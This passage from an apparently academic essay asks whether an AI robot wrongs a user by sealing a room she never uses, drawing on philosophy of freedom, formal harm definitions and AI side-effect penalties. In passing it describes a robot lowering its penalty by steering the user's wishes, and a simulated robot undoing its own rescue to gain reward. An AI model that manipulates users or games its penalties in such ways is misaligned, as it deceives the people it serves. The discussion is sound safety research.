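If Gustafsson is right, freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake, so its intrinsic value can't justify penalising the robot for taking away Ana's options. His theorem doesn't rule out that freedom has instrumental value, including non-specific instrumental value. People who want options for the same reason they want savings will happily give up parity, since free insurance is better than insurance you have to pay for, even if neither person had a choice. The designer can still penalise the loss of a room because someone might need it.

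However, the claim that freedom is part of autonomy may lead to the same contradiction, because someone who thinks options have constitutive value might find all five conditions just as plausible when they describe what a set of options contributes to an autonomous life. She could avoid the contradiction by holding that only an adequate range of options matters, since then neither a choice between two insurance plans nor the cellar need contribute anything.

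We can decide whether the cellar has intrinsic value as an option without the whole theorem. If dominated options add nothing, Ana's five rooms offer no better freedom of choice than the four that remain, because the four include the store, which dominates the cellar. Sen can therefore believe that freedom is intrinsically valuable and still let the robot seal the cellar. Someone who values significant choices and gives up harmless additions can also let the robot seal it.

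Designers should be wary, though, of giving up harmless additions, the principle that adding an option never lowers the measure of freedom. Suppose a robot's penalty counts only the rooms that some reasonable person would rank first. If the robot seals the store, the cellar becomes the best place for storage, so the count stays at four and the robot incurs no penalty. Now suppose someone builds Ana a sixth room that is slightly better than the others for every purpose. The count falls from four to one, and the robot could raise it to four again by sealing the new room.

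Someone who defends the intrinsic value of freedom by accepting that dominated options count has to treat sealing the cellar as a loss. Showing that Ana would never have used the room doesn't excuse the robot, because on Hurka's view the options a person refuses are part of what makes her an agent. With five rooms, Ana uses one and refuses four. Without the cellar she refuses three, just as she would without the library, though losing the library also takes away a place to read. The penalty for sealing the cellar can be small, but it has to be more than zero even if everyone is certain that the store will always be better.

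The employee's case makes this position hard to accept. If she gains nothing worth having from an offer of lower pay, then being able to refuse a clearly worse option is not valuable in itself, so Ana loses nothing valuable in itself when she can no longer refuse the cellar.

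## Whether removing an unused option can wrong someone it does not harm

If Ana loses nothing of value when the robot seals her cellar, the robot seems to do her no harm. Yet many people would think she had a complaint if she came home to find the door bricked up and nobody had asked her. They may be mistaken, or they may be objecting to something other than harm.

### The comparative account of harm

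On the comparative account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off, on balance, than she would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition.

Suppose Ana's well-being depends only on outcomes, meaning what she does, gets and feels. She keeps her boxes in the store whether or not the robot seals the cellar, so her life goes the same way and the robot has not harmed her. On the comparative account, harm depends on what *would* have happened, and removing an option that nobody would have used changes only what *could* have happened.

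The comparative account has well-known problems. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss two that the philosopher Ben Bradley thought very serious. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. In the other, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though he only failed to benefit him.

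Neither problem helps to show that the robot harmed Ana. In the first case the account leaves out a harm, but a man is dead and the only question is what to blame for his death, whereas nothing bad has happened to Ana's boxes. In the second case the account implies too much harm. Anyone who thinks that merely losing an option harms Ana has to deny that only outcomes matter to her well-being.

### Locke's locked room and Sen's fasting case

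John Locke described such a case in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays, unaware that he cannot leave. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to go.

The case shows that people can lack a freedom without feeling frustrated, but not that the lack is bad for them. Someone who cares only about outcomes can say that the man had a lovely evening, and that we are uneasy because it could easily have gone wrong. He might have quarrelled with his friend, or the house might have caught fire. That explanation is plausible because people often have reason to leave a room, and few of us would worry about him if the locked door had led only to a cupboard.

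An outcome-only view has more difficulty with Sen's comparison of a starving person with an equally hungry one who is fasting by choice. If Sen is right that the person fasting is better off, a thief who empties her larder during the fast makes her worse off, even though she would not have eaten anything.

A defender of the outcome-only view can redescribe this case too. Sen pointed out that fasting means going hungry when you could eat. After the theft, the woman can no longer fast but only starve, which is a different outcome. On the comparative account, the theft then harms her.

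But this kind of redescription needs a limit. We could also say that Ana used to keep her boxes in the store *when she could have used the cellar*, and that the robot has ended this. If every choice counts as a different outcome whenever the alternatives change, every lost option changes an outcome, and the outcome-only view is no longer distinct from Carter's. The natural limit is to accept a redescription only if it picks out something people have reason to care about. Sen's case then supports a penalty for emptying the larder, because fasting has a religious meaning that depends on being able to eat. It does not support one for sealing the cellar, because keeping boxes out of a damp cellar has no such meaning.

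### Freedom and how people ought to treat one another

Someone can wrong you without making you worse off. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. You never find out, and your life goes exactly as it would have gone. He has still wronged you, because it was up to you who slept there.

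Some philosophers similarly hold that freedom matters because people can set their own ends, which gives others a reason not to interfere with them. Most of the arguments so far have instead treated freedom as something that makes a life or a situation better. Ralf Bader, who defends a view of the first kind, says that we have reason to promote freedom if it is a good, but to respect it if its value lies in how people should treat one another.

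A robot that promoted Ana's freedom could seal her cellar and build her two sheds, since she would then have more options. It might even seal one room to stop somebody else from sealing two. A robot that respected her freedom would need her agreement to do either, because gains elsewhere don't make up for the interference.

Kramer argues that even the freedom to do something terrible to yourself has value, because other people show respect for your judgement by leaving you free to do it. On his account, taking that freedom away for your own protection is disrespectful because it shows that they don't trust you. A robot that sealed the cellar in case Ana caught a chill there would insult her in this way. But the robot in the example acts only to save itself effort, so she can't complain that it distrusts her. A better explanation of the disrespect is that the robot decided something that was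 hers to decide.

This explains why asking matters. If Ana says "Go ahead, I never use it", she no longer has a complaint. Her freedom still falls on Carter's measure, because sealing the cellar reduces the number of things she can do whether or not she agrees. Readers who think her agreement removes every reason against sealing it probably care about respect, while those who think some small loss remains probably care about freedom as a good.

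The complaint may not concern options at all. Suppose the robot leaves the cellar open but paints its door orange without asking. Ana still has the same five rooms, yet she could complain in much the same words. A penalty for lost options is therefore a poor way to express this concern, because it would not cover the painting and would still apply if Ana had agreed to have the cellar sealed.

Defenders of the respect-based view also disagree about how far it extends. Steiner remarks that we unavoidably restrict one another's freedom, since even sitting on a park bench stops everyone else from sitting in that spot. On a broad version of the view, there is some reason against every such restriction, though it is usually weak and outweighed by others. Bader objects that we have no reason at all to leave someone free to torture people, and he limits the view to things a person has a right to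 do.

A supporter of the broad version can reply that there is still some reason not to lock up people who have no intention of torturing anyone, just to make sure they don't. If they are left free, their restraint is their own doing, and leaving them free shows trust. This reply is more convincing as a point about trust than as a reason to value each terrible option. The choice between the versions makes little difference in the cellar case, because the room belongs to Ana. It would matter if the robot closed an unused path in a public park, where no particular person has the authority to agree to it.

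Perhaps a robot can't wrong anyone. In that case, Ana's complaint is against whoever designed it to act this way or put it to work in her house.

### The freedom to forgo well-being

A different argument tries to reconnect respect and harm. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, by Pietro Intropi, starts from the theories mentioned earlier that make endorsement necessary for well-being. On these theories, removing a bad option can harm a person by changing how she feels about the good one. Intropi imagines a family that locks its members in a room for the Christmas gathering. Someone who would happily have stayed may come to hate the occasion because she can't leave. She still spends Christmas with her family, but it no longer does her any good, so she is harmed on the comparative account.

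An obvious objection is that it matters only whether she *believes* the door is open. If nobody tells her it is locked, she will enjoy Christmas as much as ever, like the man in Locke's room. Intropi answers that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state should not deceive them. The first point limits the objection to unusual cases. The second concerns how a state should treat its citizens, so it explains why deceiving her would be wrong but not why she is worse off.

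The argument also has exceptions. Most people would still be glad to be alive if they had no means of killing themselves, so endorsement doesn't give us a reason to protect every freedom to do badly. Intropi therefore offers a second argument, about evidence. A government can see whether people exercise but not whether they endorse exercising, and asking them would be intrusive. If they exercise when they could have spent the day in bed, that is some evidence that they endorse it. Since any alternative could help provide such evidence, Intropi concludes that freedom has non-specific value.

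That conclusion seems too general. An alternative provides evidence only if a person who did not endorse what she was doing might have taken it. Someone who resented having to store her boxes would still choose a dry room over a damp one, so we learn nothing about Ana's attitudes from her avoiding the cellar.

The first argument applies to her more directly. If her annoyance about the bricked-up door stops her from enjoying an evening in the library, the robot has harmed her. But the harm comes from her annoyance at how the robot treated her, and asking her first would have prevented it.

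### The contented slave

Ana's present wishes may not settle whether she is wronged, even if she has no complaint once she agrees and no loss if she never wanted the room. Isaiah Berlin originally described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He withdrew this definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implied that people could become free by ceasing to want things. It would have the absurd result that a master could free his slave by training him to want only what a slave is allowed to do.

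The argument applies to any measure of loss that depends on a person's present wishes, because anyone who can change those wishes can make the measured loss disappear. This worry was somewhat theoretical when it was about tyrants and Stoic philosophers, but an AI system that talks to its user every day has many chances to influence what she wants.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that this could happen even with a system that does what its user intends. In the paper's simulations, a system recommends choices to a person and favours those more likely to succeed. Its recommendations also change how much she values each choice. These two conditions are enough to make her stop considering the other options over many interactions. Because the simulations assume that recommendations change what people value, they show how such a process could work but not how strongly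 real assistants affect people.

A penalty based on present wishes could make the problem worse, because the robot could reduce it by talking Ana out of using a room as well as by leaving the room open. Suppose the penalty for sealing a room is the probability that Ana will want to use it, which is 0.3 for the library. If the robot keeps suggesting films until the probability that she wants to read falls to 0.05, the penalty for sealing the library falls to a sixth of what it was.

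The designer could remove this incentive by fixing the goal weights before the robot arrives. But then the penalty would not reflect changes that Ana makes for good reasons, such as taking up carpentry after a class she enjoyed. Cote requires a change of mind to be an appropriate response to something learnt. That is the right distinction, but it is hard to apply here because the robot would have to judge its own influence on her.

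Berlin's argument is a strong objection to a robot that seals the library, but it doesn't show that losing the cellar wrongs Ana. A loss is a bare option loss if no plausible goal would have led anyone to use the room, and changing Ana's wishes doesn't change which goals are plausible. She also preferred a dry store without being trained to. The test could still go wrong if designers decide which goals are plausible by observing what people want. An assistant that advised millions of people could narrow all their wishes, and a library might then look like a room nobody would use.

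Similarly, Ana's consent removes her complaint only if it is free and informed. If the robot wore her down over several weeks, or left out something she would have wanted to know, she keeps that complaint and gains another about how it got her consent.

### Formal definitions of harm written for AI

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid harm need a definition that a computer can apply. Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. They compare the robot's action *a* with a default action *ā*, such as leaving things alone. For a given context *x* and actual outcome *y*, the harm is

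h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here *y\** is an outcome that the default action might have produced, P(*y\**) is its probability given what actually happened, and U is how good things are for the person. The formula adds up only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default.

An example shows why this differs from comparing averages. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Four fifths of patients survive under either treatment. But the first never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0. The second kills a fifth of the half who would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

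In the cellar example, suppose the default is to leave the cellar open. If U depends only on how well Ana can do what she wants, the expected harm of a bare option loss is zero, because she does equally well either way. If the store has a 0.05 chance of being unusable, the expected harm is 0.003, the same as the backup value calculated earlier.

The Richens, Beard and Thompson scheme also lets a designer make the robot more cautious by multiplying the harm by a number λ and subtracting the result from the robot's objective, which already counts the loss once. With λ = 10, the robot treats a loss of 0.003 as if it were 0.033. Losing an option nobody would use still counts as zero, however large λ is, because the scheme assigns it no harm to multiply.

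That result depends on how the designer defines U, which can take into account the action as well as the outcome. Richens and colleagues suggest that an investor might mind losses caused by her AI assistant more than losses caused by the market. Similarly, Ana might mind the robot sealing a room without asking. If this lowers U by 0.02, the expected harm is 0.02. The formula therefore counts disrespect as harm only if the designer has already decided that it makes Ana worse off.

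Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead of a default action. Roughly, on their definition an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default depends on the context. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who ends up worse off than he could expect to be, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. If only outcomes count, we can't show that the robot harmed Ana by arguing that people can expect to find their houses as they left them. However high we set the default, the second condition fails, because she would have been no better off if the robot had left the cellar open. Her boxes would still have ended up in the same store, whereas the waiter would have had more money with a tip.

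The list of alternatives can also change whether an action counts as harm. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, swerving was better for him. But Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have escaped unhurt. If alerting him is added to the list, he has a much stronger claim that he was harmed. Adding "ask Ana first" to the robot's list has no such effect if her boxes end up in the store whatever she answers, because on this definition asking matters only when it leads to a better outcome.

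Later technical work still mostly focuses on outcomes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls a definition of harm based on outcome utilities and a default utility an appealing starting point for safety specifications, the rules against which designers would verify a system. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm with a two-valued utility, which is too coarse to record a slight loss. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action that is better on average still harms an individual whose outcome is worse than it would have been under the alternative. None of these papers counts the mere loss of an option as harm unless the designer includes having the option in the outcome.

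Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, criticise definitions that count how many people an action leaves worse off. In their invented trial of tuberculosis patients, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones for at least half. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A robot using such a test could make two changes to Ana's house, each an improvement on most days, and leave it worse than the original on most days.

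Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking. Their three treatments then tie, because the size of each gain and loss counts as well as its frequency. But the averages are also equal with and without the cellar, so sealing it isn't a harm under this definition either.

Ana's complaint fits more easily into the lists of harms that researchers use to classify what AI systems do. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) includes the loss of a person's ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. Sealing the cellar frustrates no plausible goal, but it arguably takes a decision away from her. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) has a category called "Liberty Harm", which covers unjustified restrictions on movement, decision-making and personal autonomy. This could include sealing the cellar even if Ana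 never wanted to go in, but someone would first have to decide whether saving a robot a little effort justifies closing a room in her house without asking.

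## What experiments show about people's wish to keep options

Ana might want the cellar to stay open even though she has no wish to use it. Sealing it would still be a bare option loss, because the definition used here concerns only goals that would lead somebody to use the room. But sealing it would frustrate her goal of keeping the option. If most people want choices for their own sake, having choices is a plausible goal, and a designer who weighs people's goals ought to include it.

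Psychologists and economists have tested whether people wish to keep options, usually by seeing whether they give up money to have a choice. When these researchers conclude that choice has "intrinsic value", they mean that people want it more than its usefulness can explain. That doesn't show that choice is valuable for its own sake. Some people would pay to avoid a hotel room numbered 13, even though there is nothing bad about the number. Still, a robot that books their rooms has a reason to take their wish to avoid it into account.

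### Paying to stop a door from vanishing

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. Clicking on a door moved the player into that room and paid nothing, while each click inside a room paid a few cents, with the amount varying at random. In one version the doors always stayed available, while in the other a door shrank with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks unless the player went back to it.

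In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so the most profitable plan was to pick any room and stay there. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could vanish. Compared with staying put, switching cost them 8 per cent of their earnings when the doors were permanent and 14 per cent when they could vanish.

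But the players did not know that the rooms paid the same on average. A person who can't come back later has more reason to look around now, so some of the extra switching may have been sensible exploration. The second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, tested this by giving some players a practice game and telling others that the averages were equal. Both groups switched less than players with no information, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. The researchers found no clear sign that information had weakened the effect of the threat.

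Some players also moved to another room, clicked once and went straight back, which used three clicks to learn the result of one. This happened an average of 0.36 times per game when doors could vanish and 0.07 times when they couldn't. The behavior is hard to explain as a search for information, though it was rare in both versions.

In the third experiment, with 86 people, some players also paid 3 cents for each switch. Counting both those who paid and those who didn't, players switched an average of 13.26 times when doors could vanish and 5.36 times when they couldn't. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching, but they list the average payment as 10 cents a click, so the charge would have raised the cost by less than a third. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that people will pay a lot to keep a door.

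The fourth experiment tested whether people wanted the options or just disliked losing them. In three new versions, players could press a button to bring back a vanished door for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When this was free, players could always enter any room with one click, just as if the doors were permanent.

| Version | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.06 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.76 |
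| Player can restore a door free | 10.38 |
| Player can restore a door for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Player can restore a door for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who cared only about what they could still do should have behaved the same way in the first and third versions, but players switched far more when a door could vanish and come back. Shin and Ariely conclude that players mostly wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of losing a door. But with only 91 people across five versions, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between 10.38 and 12.76, so a wish for flexibility may explain part of the effect.

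This is also the only one of the four experiments in which some rooms were worse on average than others. The rooms paid an average of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents per click, so a player who wanted money and knew the averages would have had no reason to choose either of the worse rooms. But players had to discover the averages for themselves, and the payments overlapped. A single click could pay as much as 5.9 cents in the worst room and as little as 1.2 cents in the best. Players probably made some of their visits to poor rooms to find out which room was best.

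If Shin and Ariely are right that the cause is an aversion to loss, Ana may hate losing her cellar and yet be unwilling to pay anything to have an identical one dug. Someone who values the number of her options should care about gaining a cellar as well as losing one. Ana's distress would be a reason for the robot to leave the cellar alone, but only if she noticed the loss, so that reason would not cover a room she has forgotten she owns.

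### Keeping a decision for oneself

A different group of experiments looks at who makes a decision. Someone may refuse to delegate because she expects to decide better than the other person, or because she dislikes the risk of relying on him. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to remove these explanations:

1. A participant states the terms on which she would only just be willing to hand a decision to someone else.
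2. On those terms, keeping the decision and handing it over each give her certain chances of certain sums of money. Each is in effect a lottery.
3. The researchers later ask her what the same two lotteries are worth to her when no decision comes with them.

If the participant cared only about money, she would value the two lotteries equally, because she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Suppose she values the lottery from delegating at 12 and the one from keeping the decision at 10. She then required an extra 2 to give up the decision. Her attitude to risk can't explain this difference, because she faced the same risks both times. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants similarly valued decision rights beyond their usefulness.

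The method deals well with expected usefulness, but mistakes are harder to rule out, because a person who misjudged the terms in step 1 would also seem to want a premium. *The intrinsic value of choice* reports a simpler task that addresses one such mistake, overconfidence. Participants learned a task and estimated their own accuracy, so the researchers could work out when each person should delegate by her own estimate. People still kept the decision too often, whether they stood to gain or lose money, and they seemed to know that they were giving up money. According to the paper's discussion, participants were slightly overconfident on average, but this did not account for their behaviour.

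In both experiments, a person who delegates loses control over all the options, including the good ones, whereas Ana can still choose among four rooms after the robot seals the fifth. Neither experiment is therefore about dominated options. The results are more relevant to Ana's complaint that the robot made a decision about her house without asking. People evidently want to make such decisions themselves and will pay to do so.

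### Choosing when the extra option is worthless

People also seem to enjoy the prospect of choosing. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) scanned the brains of 18 people during a game with two keys, which had the same odds of each prize. A symbol announced whether the player would choose a key or have to press the one the computer had picked. Players rated the symbols that announced a choice as more likable than the others. The choice symbols also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* reports a similar response in the putamen, another part of the striatum.

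Leotti and Delgado did not tell the players the odds, so players may have hoped to work out which key paid better. Brain scans can't distinguish this hope from valuing choice itself, because the striatum also responds when people expect money. The keys were equally good, so neither was dominated.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) tested a situation much closer to the case of the cellar. Players first practised until they had learned how often each of the pictures paid. Then, in each round, they picked either "free" or "forced". If they picked "free", they chose between two pictures. If they picked "forced", they had to select a picture the computer had chosen.

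In one part of the first experiment, which had 58 players, the forced picture always paid. One of the free pictures also always paid, and the other never did. Picking "free" therefore only added an option that was clearly worse than the one the player would have had anyway. Players still picked "free" 66 per cent of the time, about as often as when both free pictures paid equally well.

Expected usefulness can't explain this preference, since nobody could do better than the forced picture. Players did slightly worse after picking "free", because they occasionally chose the wrong picture and won only 98.9 per cent of the time. Curiosity doesn't explain it well either, since players already knew the pictures' rewards and their preference for "free" did not fade as the rounds went on. They also weren't looking for variety, since they nearly always chose the same picture. In another experiment,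 the computer picked at random between two forced pictures, so "forced" offered more variety, but players still picked "free" 69 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested how much reward a further 36 players would give up to choose for themselves. The better free picture gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent, while the researchers raised the odds for the forced picture from block to block. Players picked "free" in 68 per cent of rounds when the forced picture also gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, in 49 per cent when it did so 85 per cent of the time, and in 39 per cent when it did so 95 per cent of the time. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average player was indifferent when "forced" was worth about 17 per cent more than "free".

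This is the best evidence that a dominated option can matter to people, and it is awkward for Gustafsson, who thinks that adding one does not increase the value of someone's freedom of choice. But he has a good reply. A player who picks "forced" has one fewer option, and the computer also tells her which picture to take. She may dislike taking orders. Gustafsson's employee, whose boss lets her take a lower salary, was not taking orders about her salary before the offer, so the offer does not free her from any.

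The wish may also be a habit people acquire because choices are usually useful. Researchers have found a preference for choice in rats, pigeons and monkeys, which presumably have no concept of autonomy. A person whose choices have mostly served her well could come to like having them, even in a laboratory where they are of no use. Her wish would be real, and a designer could give it some weight, but it would be little evidence about whether freedom has intrinsic value.

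### People who would rather not choose

Not everyone in these experiments wanted a choice. Munuera and colleagues found that 16 of the 58 players in their first experiment, or 28 per cent, behaved as if they were paying attention to the worst thing that could happen after "free". A simplified version of the model is

value of "free" = β × best + (1 − β) × worst + bonus

where *best* and *worst* are the chances that the two free pictures pay, β is the weight the player puts on the better one, and the bonus is what she gets from choosing for herself.

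When every picture pays half the time, a player with a β of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.1 values "free" at 0.6 and "forced" at 0.5, so she picks "free". When one free picture always pays and the other never does, "free" is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 to her and "forced" is worth 1, so she picks "forced". The most cautious players did avoid "free", even though they rarely or never chose the bad picture, so an option they would not have used was a burden to them. Most of the cautious players also had a positive bonus in their best-fitting model, so the same person can like choosing but dislike what a particular choice exposes her to.

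People may also give up choices when they are bad at making them. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports that ineffective decision-makers gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. They valued security more than this freedom, but they may still have placed some value on it.

The best-known evidence against offering more choice comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 jams for customers to taste in a food shop. Of those who stopped at the small display, 30 per cent later bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 later experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis and found that, on average, offering more options made almost no difference, although results varied widely between studies. Alexander Chernev and colleagues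 argued in a 2015 meta-analysis that the effect depends on the circumstances, with large assortments causing more problems when the options were complex, the decision was difficult or people did not know what they wanted.

None of those conditions applies to Ana's cellar, an option she can reject without effort. Jar sales are also a poor measure of whether customers were glad to have the choice. These studies therefore don't justify the robot sealing the cellar for Ana's own good.

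### From one option to two, and from four to five

Apart from the door game, the experiments that favour choice don't test the loss of one option among several, and neither do Rose's and Pontara's cases. How much these experiments imply about Ana's fifth room depends on whether people want to have any choice at all or to have more options.

Suppose we borrow the figure of 17 per cent and say that if Ana's best room is worth 1 to her, having a second room to choose from adds 0.17, even if she would never use it. If she only wants to have a choice, the whole 0.17 is there with two rooms, and sealing the fifth costs nothing. But perhaps each further room adds something, as in the formula used earlier to answer Pellegrino, in which the value of having *n* options is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*. If the second room adds 0.17, that formula implies a limit of 0.34, and losing the fifth room costs

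0.34 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 0.017

This is a tenth of what the second room added but more than five times the cellar's backup value of 0.003 in the earlier example. Munuera and colleagues' results fit either assumption. To tell the two assumptions apart, an experimenter could let people choose between a game with four buttons and the same game with a fifth button that everyone knows will never pay.

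## How AI side-effect penalties weigh a lost option

Designers of penalties for lost options can't wait for that experiment, because they have to assign some number to the fifth room. The best-known penalties date from 2018 to 2020, and their standard forms treat Ana's cellar the same as her garden room, mainly because equal treatment is a simple place to start.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018 to correct a fault in an earlier kind of penalty, which depended only on whether the robot could still return to the baseline. That penalty reached its maximum after any irreversible action, so a robot that had broken one vase could break a hundred more without increasing it. Similarly, a robot that had sealed Ana's cellar could also seal her library with no further penalty.

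The newer penalty takes every state of the world into account:

d = (1/N) × Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, *b* is the baseline and *c* is the state the robot has produced. R(b, s) measures how easily the robot could get from *b* to the state *s*, from 0 if it has no chance to 1 if it is certain to get there. The designer calculates how much harder each state has become to reach, counts any that have become easier as zero, and takes the average.

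Suppose we treat the five rooms as five end states. Sealing the cellar lowers its reachability, R, from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1/5, or 0.2. Sealing the garden room also brings a penalty of 0.2. In another version of the formula, reachability shrinks by 1 per cent for every step needed to reach a room, so the robot incurs a small penalty for making a room harder to reach. If it stacks boxes in a corridor so that the library is fifteen steps away instead of five, the penalty is (0.951 − 0.860)/5, or about 0.018.

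Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid where a robot had to push a box aside to reach its goal. Pushing the box down was quicker but wedged it in a corner, while pushing it to the right left it movable. The robot couldn't restore the exact starting position after either push, so with the earlier penalty it took the quicker route. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

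The choice of baseline also affected what the robot did. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a hungry customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. A robot that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. Another robot was rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt. When its baseline was the world in which it had never acted, several versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both behaviours.

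The baseline determines which losses count against the robot. It doesn't determine how much each of them counts.

### Staying able to do later tasks

In the future-task method, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, the robot earns an extra reward for remaining able to do whatever people may ask of it next:

extra reward = β × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next, Vᵢ is how well the robot could do that task from where it is now, and β sets how much later tasks count relative to the current one. The robot receives this reward in full when its current task ends, and a small fraction of it at each earlier step. Each possible later task is to reach a particular state of the world, and each has probability 1/N. If the five rooms are the states to reach and we ignore the number of steps, the extra reward is β while every room is open and 0.8β after the robot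 seals any one of them.

A robot that maximised this reward might take food from someone about to eat it, because some of the possible tasks involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second robot that has done nothing. For each task, they count the time taken by whichever robot would be slower, so the real robot gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that when every action has a predictable result, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so a robot would treat the cellar the same way under either method.

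The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run of a task. In the last two columns, a robot collecting coins could save time by pushing boxes into places it could never move them out of.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
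| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, with a baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, even though its world was very small. The approximation worked on that puzzle, but the robot misplaced about one box per run.

Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could without stopping the robot from finishing its current task. That is a sensible way to test whether a method can prevent side effects, but the size of the penalty then doesn't reflect how bad the side effects are. With β set that high, Ana's robot might go to a lot of trouble to keep the cellar open because of a rough guess about what she might want.

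### Where the value judgement enters

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also contains a general formula that covers relative reachability and several other penalties:

d = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(c))

Here each *x* is something the designer treats as a source of value, such as reaching a particular state. Vₓ is how much of that value the robot can obtain from a given state, and wₓ is the weight given to *x*. The function *f* determines whether only losses count or gains count as well. For relative reachability, every weight is 1/N and only losses count.

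The dispute about the cellar is largely about the weights, wₓ. Suppose we change only the weights, replacing the equal ones with the evidence-based ones used earlier, which give 0.4 to the garden room and 0 to the cellar. The penalty for sealing the cellar falls from 0.2 to 0, and the penalty for sealing the garden room rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who follows Steiner in counting each room alike could accept the equal weights, and Ronald Dworkin could accept the evidence-based ones.

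Krakovna and colleagues are not committed to equal weights. They say that people often care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Their 2020 paper makes a similar suggestion about the probabilities of future tasks. Equal weights have the same effect as valuing freedom for its own sake, but the designers seem to have chosen them because they had nothing better.

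The choice of sources also matters. If the sources are rooms and the cellar has a weight of zero, the robot could seal the cellar without penalty even after the store had burnt down. To avoid this, a designer could use purposes as the sources, and count storage as worth 1 with the store open and 0.6 with only the cellar open. The cellar would then become valuable once the store was gone. A penalty based on single end states can't represent such a goal, so the designer would need one based on more general goals.

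### What random goals protect

Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses goals of this more general kind. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which are not part of the robot's task, and reduces its reward for an action *a* as follows:

reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is how well the robot could achieve goal *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after pausing instead. Dividing by the second sum keeps the result from depending on the units the designer uses to measure success. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's view of how wrong the original reward might be.

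If there is one auxiliary goal for each room, sealing the cellar changes one Q from 1 to 0, and the penalty is λ/5. But the best-known result about this method concerns goals that nobody designed. We can model such goals by having each one give every room a random score between 0 and 1. The robot's ability to achieve a goal is the score of the best open room. With *n* rooms open, that score averages n/(n + 1), so sealing one of five rooms lowers the average from 0.833 to 0.8. Dividing the drop by 0.833 gives a penalty of 0.04λ.

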